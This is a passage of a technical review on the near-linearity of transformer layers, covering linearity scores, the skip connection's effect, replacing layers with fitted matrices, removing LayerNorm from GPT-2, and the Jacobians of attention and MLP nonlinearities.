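Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the score at checkpoints saved during the pretraining of several open models. Averaged over layers, it gradually falls in every model they examined, though it remains close to 1. The map from one layer to the next therefore becomes less linear with more training. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) compares MLPs individually with their best linear fits and states in its title that linear recoverability is "learned, not architectural".

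Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model receives further training on a narrower task, had the opposite effect on a different score. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three question-answering and inference tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, and as reward models, which learn to tell which of two answers people prefer. They then measured the change in the score without the skip connection, and it rose in all 28 combinations:

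| Model | MultiRC | BoolQ | CB | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | +0.085 | +0.217 | +0.048 | +0.060 |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.055 | +0.382 | +0.088 | +0.062 |
| OPT-2.7B | +0.061 | +0.356 | +0.066 | +0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.141 | +0.051 | +0.081 | +0.194 |
| GPT-2 | +0.085 | +0.048 | +0.004 | +0.092 |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.049 | +0.023 | +0.025 | +0.085 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.040 | +0.037 | +0.028 | +0.038 |

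The rise in linearity during fine-tuning is consistent, but its size ranges from 0.004 to 0.382, and some estimates are uncertain, such as 0.081 ± 0.070 for Llama 2 on CB. The paper presents the rise as a reversal of the trend during pretraining, but the pretraining curves include the skip connection and the fine-tuning figures leave it out. The update could therefore become more linear in both phases without contradicting either measurement.

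Razzhigaev and colleagues also tried to influence linearity directly. They trained small models of the Mistral design, with 150 and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-like text, and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{cosine}} = \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(h_i, h_{i-1})\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

The penalty is small when a token's vectors at neighbouring layers point the same way. It lowered the linearity score at every layer (the score without the skip connection, according to the paper's conclusion), although one would expect it to make each layer closer to the identity map and so more linear. Performance also improved, with the mean over ten SuperGLUE measures rising from 43.33 to 46.06 in the 650M model and from 41.10 to 42.78 in the 150M model. The larger model's average mark for story completions, graded by GPT-4, rose from 5.39 to 6.08.

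Razzhigaev and colleagues suspect that the model compensates for the reduced difference between layers with stronger nonlinear processing. A more mundane possibility is that the model raises the cosine similarity between layers by giving all tokens a large shared component, which the linearity score subtracts when it centres the data. The penalty would then not constrain how the layers change the differences between tokens.

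The gains in performance are modest evidence that nonlinearity is useful. In the 650M model, eight of the ten measures improved and two got worse, and the BoolQ task alone accounts for a third of the total gain. In the 150M model, four measures got worse. A penalty on the squared distance between layers, which has a similar aim, gave means of 41.64 and 40.64 at two strengths, against 41.10 without it. The cosine penalty may help training in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that lower linearity caused the improvement.

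### Removing and replacing layers

If a layer is nearly linear, a single matrix should be able to replace it. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers of a model one after another, and in other runs replaced them with fitted matrices. They then trained the replacements to reproduce the original model's activations layer by layer, a step called distillation. Removing a few layers did little harm, and replacement with distillation raised perplexity less than removal alone. Part of this advantage may come from the extra training.

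A later method, *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025), works without the training. It finds the run of consecutive blocks across which the residual stream changes direction least, deletes it, and compensates with one matrix fitted on a small dataset. The matrix multiplies only the output of the last MLP before the cut and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. At 25% compression, which removes about eight of Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks, the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score, compared with 90.3% for a method that deletes blocks without replacing them and then retrains the model.

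The effect varied widely between the tasks in this average. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 46.8 to 46.4, while HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion, fell from 71.3 to 59.4 and the Chinese idiom test CHID from 41.6 to 25.2. CMNLI, a task with three possible answers, stayed at 33.0, but that score was already at the level of guessing. Shopkhoev and colleagues report that heavier compression does need retraining.

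Errors can grow quickly when several blocks are replaced with separately fitted linear approximations. Salfati fitted matrices to the updates of Mistral 7B's blocks, which explained 17% of the first block's update and 93% of the last one's. Replacing the last block raised perplexity by 1.71 from a baseline of 11.32. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the fit worsened from 0.94 to 0.60 along the way. Each replaced block passes slightly wrong activations to the next, whose matrix was fitted to the correct ones.

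This mismatch may explain why Shopkhoev and colleagues got better results while replacing more blocks. Their method uses a single approximation for the whole run, where the stream changes least, and leaves the later blocks intact. The two studies also measure different things, since any loss of confidence affects perplexity, while multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer does.

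Salfati's paper is a single-author company preprint, and its numbers should be read with some caution. The fits used 8,192 tokens, only two for each of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, and Salfati scored them on those same tokens. The results table also lists a value of about 0.95 for GPT-2 at blocks 15, 25 and 31, although the GPT-2 model used has only 12 blocks. The perplexity figures are more reliable because Salfati measured them on held-out text.

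Another way round the problem is to let the rest of the model adapt. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that individual middle-layer MLPs are nearly linear. It linearizes twelve of these MLPs one at a time, from the centre outwards, and fine-tunes the remaining layers for 50 steps after each replacement. This tests whether a model can learn to manage without the nonlinearity, rather than whether the original model was using it.

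### Is the property exclusive to decoders?

The abstract of *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* describes the linearity as "exclusive to transformer decoders", and the version published at the ACL conference keeps the phrase. The paper doesn't test this claim, since it measures only decoders. Its limitations section says only that the findings may not carry over to encoders, in which every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

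The little evidence available points the other way. Before the paper appeared, Yom Din and colleagues had already fitted matrices between the layers of a 48-block GPT-2 and a 24-block BERT, the best-known encoder. In both models, the fitted matrix predicted later layers better than copying the earlier vector did. The difference was greater in BERT, where copying failed completely between most layers. Yom Din and colleagues also decoded the mapped vectors into words to test whether the matrices preserved anything useful. In BERT's first ten layers, the top word from the fitted matrix was among the model's own top choices in 8% to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and the number of choices counted, compared with close to zero for copying.

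These fits cover only one type of token in BERT, the mask that stands for a missing word, and they use an $R^2$ averaged over coordinates, so we cannot tell from them whether BERT would reach 0.99 on the score above. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) fitted linear maps to BERT's components and found strongly nonlinear MLPs in the middle layers, which suggests that it might not. If BERT did score lower, the reason might not be its attention to later tokens, because BERT also applies normalization on the skip path, as in the original 2017 design. A fair comparison would need encoders and decoders with the same arrangement of normalization and skip connections.

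Results are mixed for vision transformers, which are encoders that take image patches as tokens. *TOAST* (2024) replaces some of their blocks with one linear map, shared by all tokens and estimated from 500 training images. When the map replaced the last block, the final representations of DeiT-S hardly changed, but those of DINO-B deviated noticeably. Harder datasets such as ImageNet-1k also produced larger deviations. Because both models are encoders, the difference between DeiT-S and DINO-B is a reason to doubt that being an encoder or a decoder determines how linear a model's layers are.

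## How the skip connection raises the linearity score

Much of a linearity score near 1 comes from the skip connection. The block's output contains a copy of its input, so a matrix can predict most of the output without capturing anything about the update the block adds. Razzhigaev and colleagues partly attribute their scores to the small size of these updates. An exact formula gives the size of the effect.

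### The formula

Let $X$ hold the activations at a block's input, one row per token, let $Y$ hold the activations at its output, and let $U = Y - X$ hold the updates, all three centred. A matrix $A$ that predicts $Y$ from $X$ makes the error $XA - Y = X(A - I) - U$. Since $A$ can be any matrix, so can $B = A - I$, and therefore

$$\min_A \|XA - Y\|_F^2 = \min_B \|XB - U\|_F^2 = (1 - s)\,\|U\|_F^2 .$$

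Here $s$ is the linearity score of the update alone, the share of its variance that the best matrix explains. Dividing by $\|Y\|_F^2$ gives the score $S$ of the whole stream:

$$S = 1 - (1 - s)\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}.$$

Suppose the update carries 2% of the stream's squared norm, which typically makes it about 14% as long as the stream vector. If no matrix can predict any of the update ($s = 0$), the stream still scores 0.98. The score rises to 0.99 if a matrix explains half of the update's variance, and to 1 if it explains all of it.

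A block can score close to 1 even when its update scores 0. One example is a block that adds $0.28x^2$ to a one-dimensional input $x$ on $[-1, 1]$. The best-fitting line for $x^2$ on this interval is flat, so the update scores 0. But the update accounts for only about 2% of the output's variance, so the block as a whole scores 0.98.

Reading the formula backwards shows how little a score of 0.99 pins down:

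| Update's share of the squared norm, $\rho$ | Update's score $s$ if the stream scores 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.98 |

A stream score is therefore hard to interpret without $\rho$, and $\rho$ has to be computed from centred data. Published comparisons of update length with stream length usually include the average activation, which centring removes. If stream vectors have length 100 but share a component of length 80 across all tokens, only a component of length 60 varies. An update of length 10 that varies from token to token is then 1% of the stream's squared length but 2.8% of its variance.

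Scores for neighbouring layers also don't show how errors build up with depth. In a 32-block model where every update carries 2% of the squared norm and has no linear relation to anything already in the stream, each block scores 0.98. The best single matrix from the first layer to the last scores only $0.98^{32}$, or about 0.52.

### Coordinates with very high variance

The high-variance directions can raise the score on their own. In GPT-2's stream after block 3, two directions hold 90% of the variance, according to Salfati. A matrix that predicts those two perfectly scores 0.99 if it explains 90% of the variance in the other 766 directions, and still scores 0.90 if it explains none of it. The high-variance directions overlap with the outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large or variable values.

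Removing the skip connection doesn't solve this problem, because updates have large coordinates too. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports that one coordinate of an MLP output in GPT-2 has about 100 times the variance of the median coordinate. If a matrix predicted such a coordinate perfectly and explained 20% of the variance in each of the other 767, all of equal variance, the overall score would be 0.29, a mild distortion. If the large coordinate had 1,000 times the variance of the others, the score would be 0.65.

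To stop one coordinate from dominating the score, the paper computes a separate $R^2$ for each output coordinate and reports the median, which would be 0.20 in both cases. Yom Din and colleagues averaged $R^2$ over the coordinates with equal weights, which also prevents this. Neither method helps when a high-variance direction is spread over many coordinates.

### Fits on too few tokens

Fitting a matrix on too few tokens, as with the text tokens of the multimodal models, can combine with the skip connection to produce the familiar score of 0.99 even when the update is pure noise. Suppose the width is 4,096, the fit uses 8,192 tokens, and the noise has 2% of the stream's squared norm. On the tokens used for fitting, the update scores about 4,096/8,191, or 0.5, by chance alone, and the stream scores about 0.99.

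The fitted noise makes predictions worse on new tokens. For independent, normally distributed activations, the error at these sizes is about twice the update's variance, so the update's score falls to about −1, which is worse than always predicting the average. The stream's score falls only to 0.96, so it hardly shows the bad fit even on held-out text.

The score can also be too low if the linear map is trained by gradient descent and training stops too early. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate the MLP in GPT-2's second block. After 3,000 steps the layer reached an $R^2$ of about 0.25, although the exact least-squares solution scores 0.95. Gradient descent would have needed about 50,000 steps because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

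### Scoring the update alone

The direct remedy is to fit the update, divide the error by the update's own variance, and score on new text. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* does this for the MLP's part of the update in three small models, each with 12 blocks and a width of 768. It used between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens per block and held out a fifth of them for scoring.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
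|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 (ninth block) | 0.996 (third block) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.45 (second block) | 0.99 (last block) |
| Llama-160M | 0.37 (sixth block) | 0.98 (fourth block) |

Most of this variation would not show up in the stream's score. If the MLP outputs in GPT-2's third and ninth blocks each made up 2% of the squared norm, adding them to the stream would give scores of 0.9999 and 0.984. The measured differences are much larger than the sampling error, since repeating the fit on different splits of the data changed the scores by about 0.024 on average. But these values may not carry over to larger models, because all three models are tiny by current standards, and GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have quite different profiles despite having the same size and activation function.

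Salfati scored whole blocks of a larger model, Mistral 7B. The scores rise with depth, from a low score in the first block to 0.45 in the sixth, 0.58 in the sixteenth and a high score in the last. Salfati's score of about 0.95 at every depth of GPT-2 is less informative. The fit predicts only the directions that hold 95% of the update's squared size, so 0.95 is close to the highest score it can give. The score also divides by the update's squared size rather than its variance, so a constant that the block adds to every token can count as explained.

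### Comparing the matrix with a plain copy

Another way to remove the skip connection's effect is to compare the fitted matrix with the identity matrix. For centred data, copying the input gives an error of $\|U\|_F^2$. The best matrix reduces this error to $(1-s)\|U\|_F^2$, so the fraction it removes is exactly $s$.

The comparison by Yom Din and colleagues is a harder version of this test because their fitted matrices can skip many blocks at once. The matrices beat copying in both GPT-2 and BERT. In the 48-block GPT-2, the top word decoded from the matrix's output matched the full model's top word more often than the copy's did, by more than 20 percentage points for every starting layer up to about the 44th. From early layers, the matrix's top word matched the model's in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the model's ten most likely words in 62% to 82%. For BERT, the researchers checked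 by hand whether the five most likely words fitted the sentence. About 85% of the matrix's words did, compared with 53% of the copy's.

Neither copying nor the matrix includes an offset, so a constant vector that a block adds to every token counts against copying, even though adding one fixed vector would correct the error. Part of the matrix's advantage may come only from this. The matrices still worked on other kinds of text, however. When Yom Din and colleagues exchanged matrices fitted on Wikipedia and on news, the rate of matching top words changed by about 1% or less in BERT and fell by 5.5% to 8% in GPT-2. The matrices must therefore depend more on the model than on the corpus used to fit them.

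Yom Din and colleagues conclude that transformers have more linear structure than the skip connection alone can explain. The comparison with copying supports this, since copying uses only the skip connection. It doesn't support a score of 0.99 for the updates, because the matrix, though far better than copying, still misses the model's top prediction more than half the time.

### Deleting an update, averaging it or replacing it

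An approximation with a small squared error can still badly damage the model's predictions, so the most informative test replaces a layer's update and measures the loss. It compares three replacements: zero, the update's average over many tokens, and its best linear fit. Replacing the update with zero leaves only the skip connection, and the average adds a constant. The linear fit also captures the part of the update that varies linearly with the layer's input, so the difference in loss between the average and the linear fit measures how much that part helps prediction.

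On the data used for fitting, replacing an output with its average never gives a larger squared error than deleting it, but it can give a higher loss. In Mistral 7B, Salfati found that skipping the last block's MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing the MLP's output with its average raised it by 4.51. Replacing the entire last block, attention included, with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, so here the linear map does something that the skip connection cannot.

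A good fit to the update does not guarantee a small rise in perplexity either. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* replaced the MLP in the eleventh block with its linear fit, which explained 86% of the update's variance in Pythia-160M and 56% in Llama-160M. Perplexity rose by 12 in Pythia and by 8.8 in Llama, though the comparison is rough because the models start from different perplexities.

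The *ReplaceMe* method of Shopkhoev and colleagues replaces a longer stretch of a network with a matrix $T$ that acts on the last MLP output before the cut. Restricting $T$ in different ways gives a series of substitutes to compare, and setting it to the identity is the same as deleting the stretch. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with a quarter of its blocks removed. The perplexities are for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the accuracy is an average over six benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions.

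| Substitute for the removed blocks | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 3.11 | 0.70 |
| Deletion | 2,217 | 0.58 |
| Orthogonal $T$ | 701 | 0.60 |
| Diagonal $T$ | 89 | 0.62 |
| Any $T$, least squares | 21 | 0.62 |
| Any $T$, fitted to match directions | 16 | 0.63 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss is a fairer measure of the damage. Deletion adds about 6.6 to the loss per token. The best matrix reduces this increase to 1.6, recovering about three quarters of the damage, but the remaining quarter still multiplies perplexity by five. A matrix applied to the whole stream, which is closer to what the linearity score measures, does slightly better, with a perplexity of 13.5.

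Although the diagonal matrix only rescales coordinates, it does far better than the orthogonal matrix, which can rotate vectors but not change their length. Much of the damage from deletion may therefore come from coordinates having the wrong scale. Accuracy varies by only 0.05 between substitutes whose perplexities differ by a factor of 140.

*From Layers to Submodules* (Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual attention and MLP sublayers at any depth, instead of removing a run of consecutive blocks. Each removed sublayer gets its own affine map, which predicts what the sublayer would have added to the residual stream. The MLP maps can use every direction of the stream. The attention maps have rank 256 and act on each position separately, so they cannot move information between tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text when the method removes a quarter of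 the attention sublayers and a quarter of the MLPs.

| Removed sublayers | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| All deleted | 11,200 | 79 |
| Maps for attention only | 11,100 | 68 |
| Maps for MLPs only | 17.0 | 40 |
| Maps for both | 16.6 | 50 |

In Llama, the maps recover about 90% of the loss that deletion adds, nearly all of it through the MLPs. In Qwen, they recover only about a quarter, and using maps for both attention and the MLPs gives a worse result than using them for the MLPs alone. The Llama figure also somewhat overstates the maps' benefit, because the method picks MLPs partly for how well a map can approximate them, and these are not necessarily the ones whose deletion does the least harm. Cunegatti and colleagues found that the best selection rule for deletion was not the best one for replacement in 5 of 8 comparisons.

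Across five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the cost rises faster than the number of parts removed:

| Share removed | *ReplaceMe*, perplexity relative to intact model | Separate maps for sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.51× | 1.40× |
| 25% | 4.34× | 2.42× |
| 37.5% | 22.28× | 5.76× |

### Does the cause of the linearity matter?

Someone defending the near-linearity claim can accept the formula and reply that the skip connection is part of the model. Later blocks take the whole stream as input, so a matrix that predicts the stream accurately also predicts their input accurately. It makes no practical difference whether the accuracy comes from copying, because engineers can save computation with any linear replacement that barely reduces the model's performance.

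This reply has good support for single MLPs. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear fit and measured perplexity on held-out text. In GPT-2 Large, the 36 replacements raised perplexity by between 0.38% and 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one MLP from the eighth block to the sixteenth raised perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing the first raised it by 513%. For some blocks of the vision transformers in *TOAST*, even copying the block's input to its output is an effective substitute.

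The reply is weaker for long stretches of a network, where removing a quarter of the parts more than doubles perplexity even with the better of the two methods. It also concerns compression. If replacing an MLP with a matrix barely raises the loss, the matrix may approximate the MLP well, or the model may hardly need that MLP on ordinary text. The difference doesn't matter for making a smaller model, but it matters for predicting perturbations. If the block is treated as a copy, a perturbation should pass through it unchanged, whereas if it is treated as a fitted matrix, the block should transform the perturbation in a particular way. The loss on undisturbed text cannot show which prediction is right, because neither the fit nor the test includes perturbed activations.

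## Where the nonlinearity in a block comes from

The nonlinear operations in a transformer block are normalization, the softmax and the products in attention, and the activation functions in the MLP. Each has a Jacobian simple enough to write down, but the size of perturbation at which the resulting linear approximation becomes inaccurate differs between operations.

### Normalization

Without its learned scale, RMSNorm maps $x$ to $\sqrt d\,x/\|x\|$. Its Jacobian is

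$$J_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a perturbation along $x$, and the factor in front multiplies the perpendicular part by $\sqrt d/\|x\|$. In a model with $d = 4096$, a perpendicular perturbation keeps its size if the activation has length 64 and shrinks to a tenth if the activation has length 640. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use exact Jacobians like this one to compare the parts of a trained model. They find that normalization counteracts the growth of perturbations in attention and the MLPs.

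*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the corresponding matrix for LayerNorm, again without the learned scale and shift:

$$J_{\text{LN}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(P - a\,uu^\top\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $P$ removes the component along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, and $u$ is the unit vector along $Px$. The number $a$ is slightly below 1 because LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Because of $P$, LayerNorm ignores one more direction than RMSNorm, which is invariant only to rescaling, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out.

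For larger perturbations, the first-order prediction moves the output along a straight line, while the real output stays on a sphere. If a perpendicular perturbation is $r$ times as long as the activation, the error relative to the predicted change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2}-1}{r} \approx \frac r2 .$$

For a perturbation perpendicular to the activation, the error of a linear approximation to normalization is 5% of the predicted change when the perturbation is a tenth as long as the activation, 24% when it is half as long, and 41% when the two are equally long. Normalization by itself is therefore mildly nonlinear, and the error grows gradually with the size of the perturbation.

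Normalization also makes each output coordinate depend on every input coordinate, because it divides each token's vector by a single scale computed from all its entries. If all activations had the same length, that scale would be constant and RMSNorm would be linear. LayerNorm would likewise be linear if all activations had the same standard deviation.

### Running GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Researchers have used this last observation to remove the nonlinearity from trained models. They replace the standard deviation of each token's vector with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

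$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta .$$

Replacing the standard deviation $\sigma$ in LayerNorm with a constant makes the operation affine, because the mean $\mu$ is a linear function of $x$ and the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are constants. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 small by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

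Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, letting the loss settle before each new replacement. They also added a penalty that pushes the standard deviations at different token positions towards a common value. The table shows the increase in loss over whichever of two controls had the lower loss, the original model or one given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The Pile is a large mixed text collection, and the filtered version leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text.

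| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Added loss, OpenWebText | Added loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A loss increase of 0.025 raises perplexity by about 2.5%, and one of 0.096 raises it by about 10%. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate these increases. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range for the same four sizes with a different method, which fades out all the internal LayerNorms together and keeps only the final one.

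Without LayerNorm, the mean loss of GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile rose from 2.44 to 130, although the median only rose from 1.01 to 1.09. A very small number of sequences caused the increase in the mean, apparently because the model made extremely confident wrong predictions on them. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident in general. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. In the original model, a few neurons in the last MLP regulate confidence through the final normalization. After LayerNorm was removed, replacing these neurons' activations with averages no longer affected the loss.

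These experiments show that a model of this kind can learn to work without the division, but not that the original model's activations pass through LayerNorm almost linearly, because fine-tuning changed the activations too. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token position reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. In the altered model it stays between about 300 and 500, so a constant scale fits it much better. The evidence also comes only from GPT-2.

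The error in *direct logit attribution* measures what LayerNorm contributes in the original model. This method estimates how much an attention head's output adds to a token's logit directly, rather than through later blocks, by freezing the final normalization scale. Subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again gives the exact answer. In the original GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). Without LayerNorm the error is zero by construction. LayerNorm can make it this large because removing a head also rescales what all the other components contributed. A 1% change in scale moves a logit of 50 by 0.5, which can be as much as a single head adds.

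### Attention

For one receiving position, let $q$ be its query, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and value at source position $j$. The output of a head is

$$o = \sum_j p_j v_j, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. With the weights $p_j$ fixed, the head is linear in the values. The nonlinearity comes from the product of query and key, the softmax, and the product of weights and values. The derivative of the softmax is

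$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

and it follows that the head's output responds to a change in the query according to

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j p_j\,(v_j - o)(k_j - \bar k)^\top, \qquad \bar k = \sum_j p_j k_j .$$

The derivative of the head's output with respect to the query is a weighted covariance between values and keys. A small change in the query matters only if the head is attending to several positions whose keys and values differ. *Echo* (2026) proves that the derivative is exactly zero if all the weight is on one position.

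Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the largest singular value of the softmax derivative is at most 1/2. With two positions and weights $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for equal weights, 0.18 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. With $N$ equal weights, it equals $1/N$. It is therefore small when attention is concentrated on one position or spread evenly over many. In both cases, a small perturbation affects the head almost entirely through the values, and the head is locally close to a fixed weighted average.

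This near-linearity can disappear abruptly. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and the first position's score is higher by 5. The weight on the first position, and so the head's output, is 0.993. The next table shows the effect of a perturbation that lowers the difference between the scores.

| Change in score difference | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
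| −0.1 | −0.0007 | −0.0007 |
| −1 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
| −5 | −0.033 | −0.493 |
| −10 | −0.066 | −0.987 |

The Jacobian is accurate for the smallest change and wrong by a factor of about 15 for the two largest. A saturated softmax looks linear under small perturbations because it is nearly flat, but it stops being flat once another position's score gets close to the highest one.

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which both depend on the activations, so attention has no overall limit on how strongly it can amplify a perturbation if its inputs can grow without limit. In a pre-normalization transformer, normalization, which is itself nonlinear, prevents this by fixing the length of the inputs before applying the learned scale.

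### Activation functions in the MLP

An ordinary MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$ plus an offset, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}x+b)\big)\,W_{\text{in}} .$$

The input affects this Jacobian only through the slopes $\phi'$, one per hidden unit. With ReLU, each slope is 0 or 1, so the Jacobian changes only when some unit's input crosses zero. Each crossing adds or subtracts a rank-one matrix, the outer product of that unit's output and input weights.

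GPT-2 uses GELU, which replaces the corner in ReLU with a smooth bend. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* attributes the near-linearity of many MLPs partly to this shape, because GELU is close to $x$ for inputs above 1 and close to 0 below −3. The upper threshold is loose, since GELU(1) is 0.84. The shape alone also doesn't explain the near-linearity, because a unit that is on for some tokens and off for others is nearly linear on each side of the bend, but no single line fits both sides. For one matrix to fit the whole dataset, most units would have to stay on the same side for nearly all tokens, or their errors would have to cancel.

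The gated MLPs in Llama models, known as SwiGLU, compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_g x)\odot(W_u x)\big].$$

Swish is close to its input when that input is large and positive, so a SwiGLU unit's output approaches the product of two linear functions of $x$, which is quadratic. A ReLU or GELU unit instead becomes linear at large positive inputs. The table compares one hidden unit of each kind at an input of 2. For SwiGLU, both branches start at 2 and change together.

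| Unit | Predicted, step of −0.5 | Actual | Predicted, step of −4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.50 | −0.50 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| GELU | −0.54 | −0.55 | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| SwiGLU | −1.97 | −1.68 | −15.8 | −3.0 |

### How much of an MLP a linear map recovers

The earliest measurements, by Zhao and colleagues, used BERT. They trained a linear layer to match the direction of each component's output and scored the match by cosine similarity. Even a poor approximation scores well when a component's outputs all point in roughly the same direction, so they corrected the score for the average similarity between random outputs. Over the first three layers, the MLPs became less linear and the attention sublayers more linear. Both scores stayed level until about the tenth of the twelve layers, then rose.

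Zhao and colleagues rightly declined to compare the two scores directly. Their linear layer takes one token at a time as input, so it cannot reproduce a weighted average over other tokens, even though that average is linear if the weights are fixed. They did find that removing attention hurt performance on an inference task more than removing the MLPs. Replacing the MLPs with their linear approximations worked about as well as deleting them, which suggests that the MLPs help through their nonlinear part. They fitted the linear layers with only three epochs of gradient descent, so the approximations may have fallen short of the best linear fit.

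Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, avoided this problem by using exact least squares on almost 900,000 tokens. In every layer of BERT, the best linear map left between 30% and 60% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained. They wanted to write each BERT embedding as a sum of contributions from the input, attention, the MLPs and the offsets. They treated attention weights and normalization scales as numbers that rescale vectors, so the MLP was the only obstacle to this decomposition. The resulting linearity is input-specific, because those numbers change with every input.

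*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports a much wider range in its three small decoders, where a block with a higher score can be linear in fewer directions. In GPT-2's third block, which scores 0.996, one dominant direction is linear and most of the rest is not. The median output coordinate scores only 0.16, and a rank-1 matrix achieves at least 90% of the full fit. Pythia-160M's first block has a lower score of 0.92 but is linear in most directions. Its median coordinate scores 0.89, and a matrix needs rank 376 to achieve at least 90% of the full fit.

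The scores depend on the model but hardly on the text. For each model, the profiles of scores across blocks on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles correlate at 0.95 or higher. In two blocks of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance. The paper presents this result as no more than a rough indication, but it is a reason not to assume that the high scores of smaller models hold for larger ones.

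The same study tested whether the unexplained part consists of simple products, as the SwiGLU formula might suggest. It kept the best linear map fixed, added 16 products of two linear functions of the input, and trained only those products. They improved the score by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most, and they helped strongly nonlinear blocks no more than others. A SwiGLU layer has thousands of units, each with its own product, so 16 products may be too few.

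Another way to measure the linear part is to give an interpretable substitute for the MLP a linear path of its own. A *transcoder* imitates an MLP with a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active for each token, so that researchers can try to assign a meaning to each unit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear term to this design:

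$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 ,$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Without $W_{\text{skip}}$, the Jacobian of the transcoder has rank at most $K$, while the local linear map of a real MLP has a much higher rank. In Pythia-160M, inserting a transcoder with $K = 32$ raised the model's loss by 1.23%, and the linear term reduced this to 0.73%. With $K = 64$, it reduced the increase from 1.46% to 0.59%. The units were no harder to interpret. The linear term therefore captures a substantial part of the MLP's effect that the sparse units miss, although Paulo and colleagues didn't compare $W_{\text{skip}}$ with the best linear fit.

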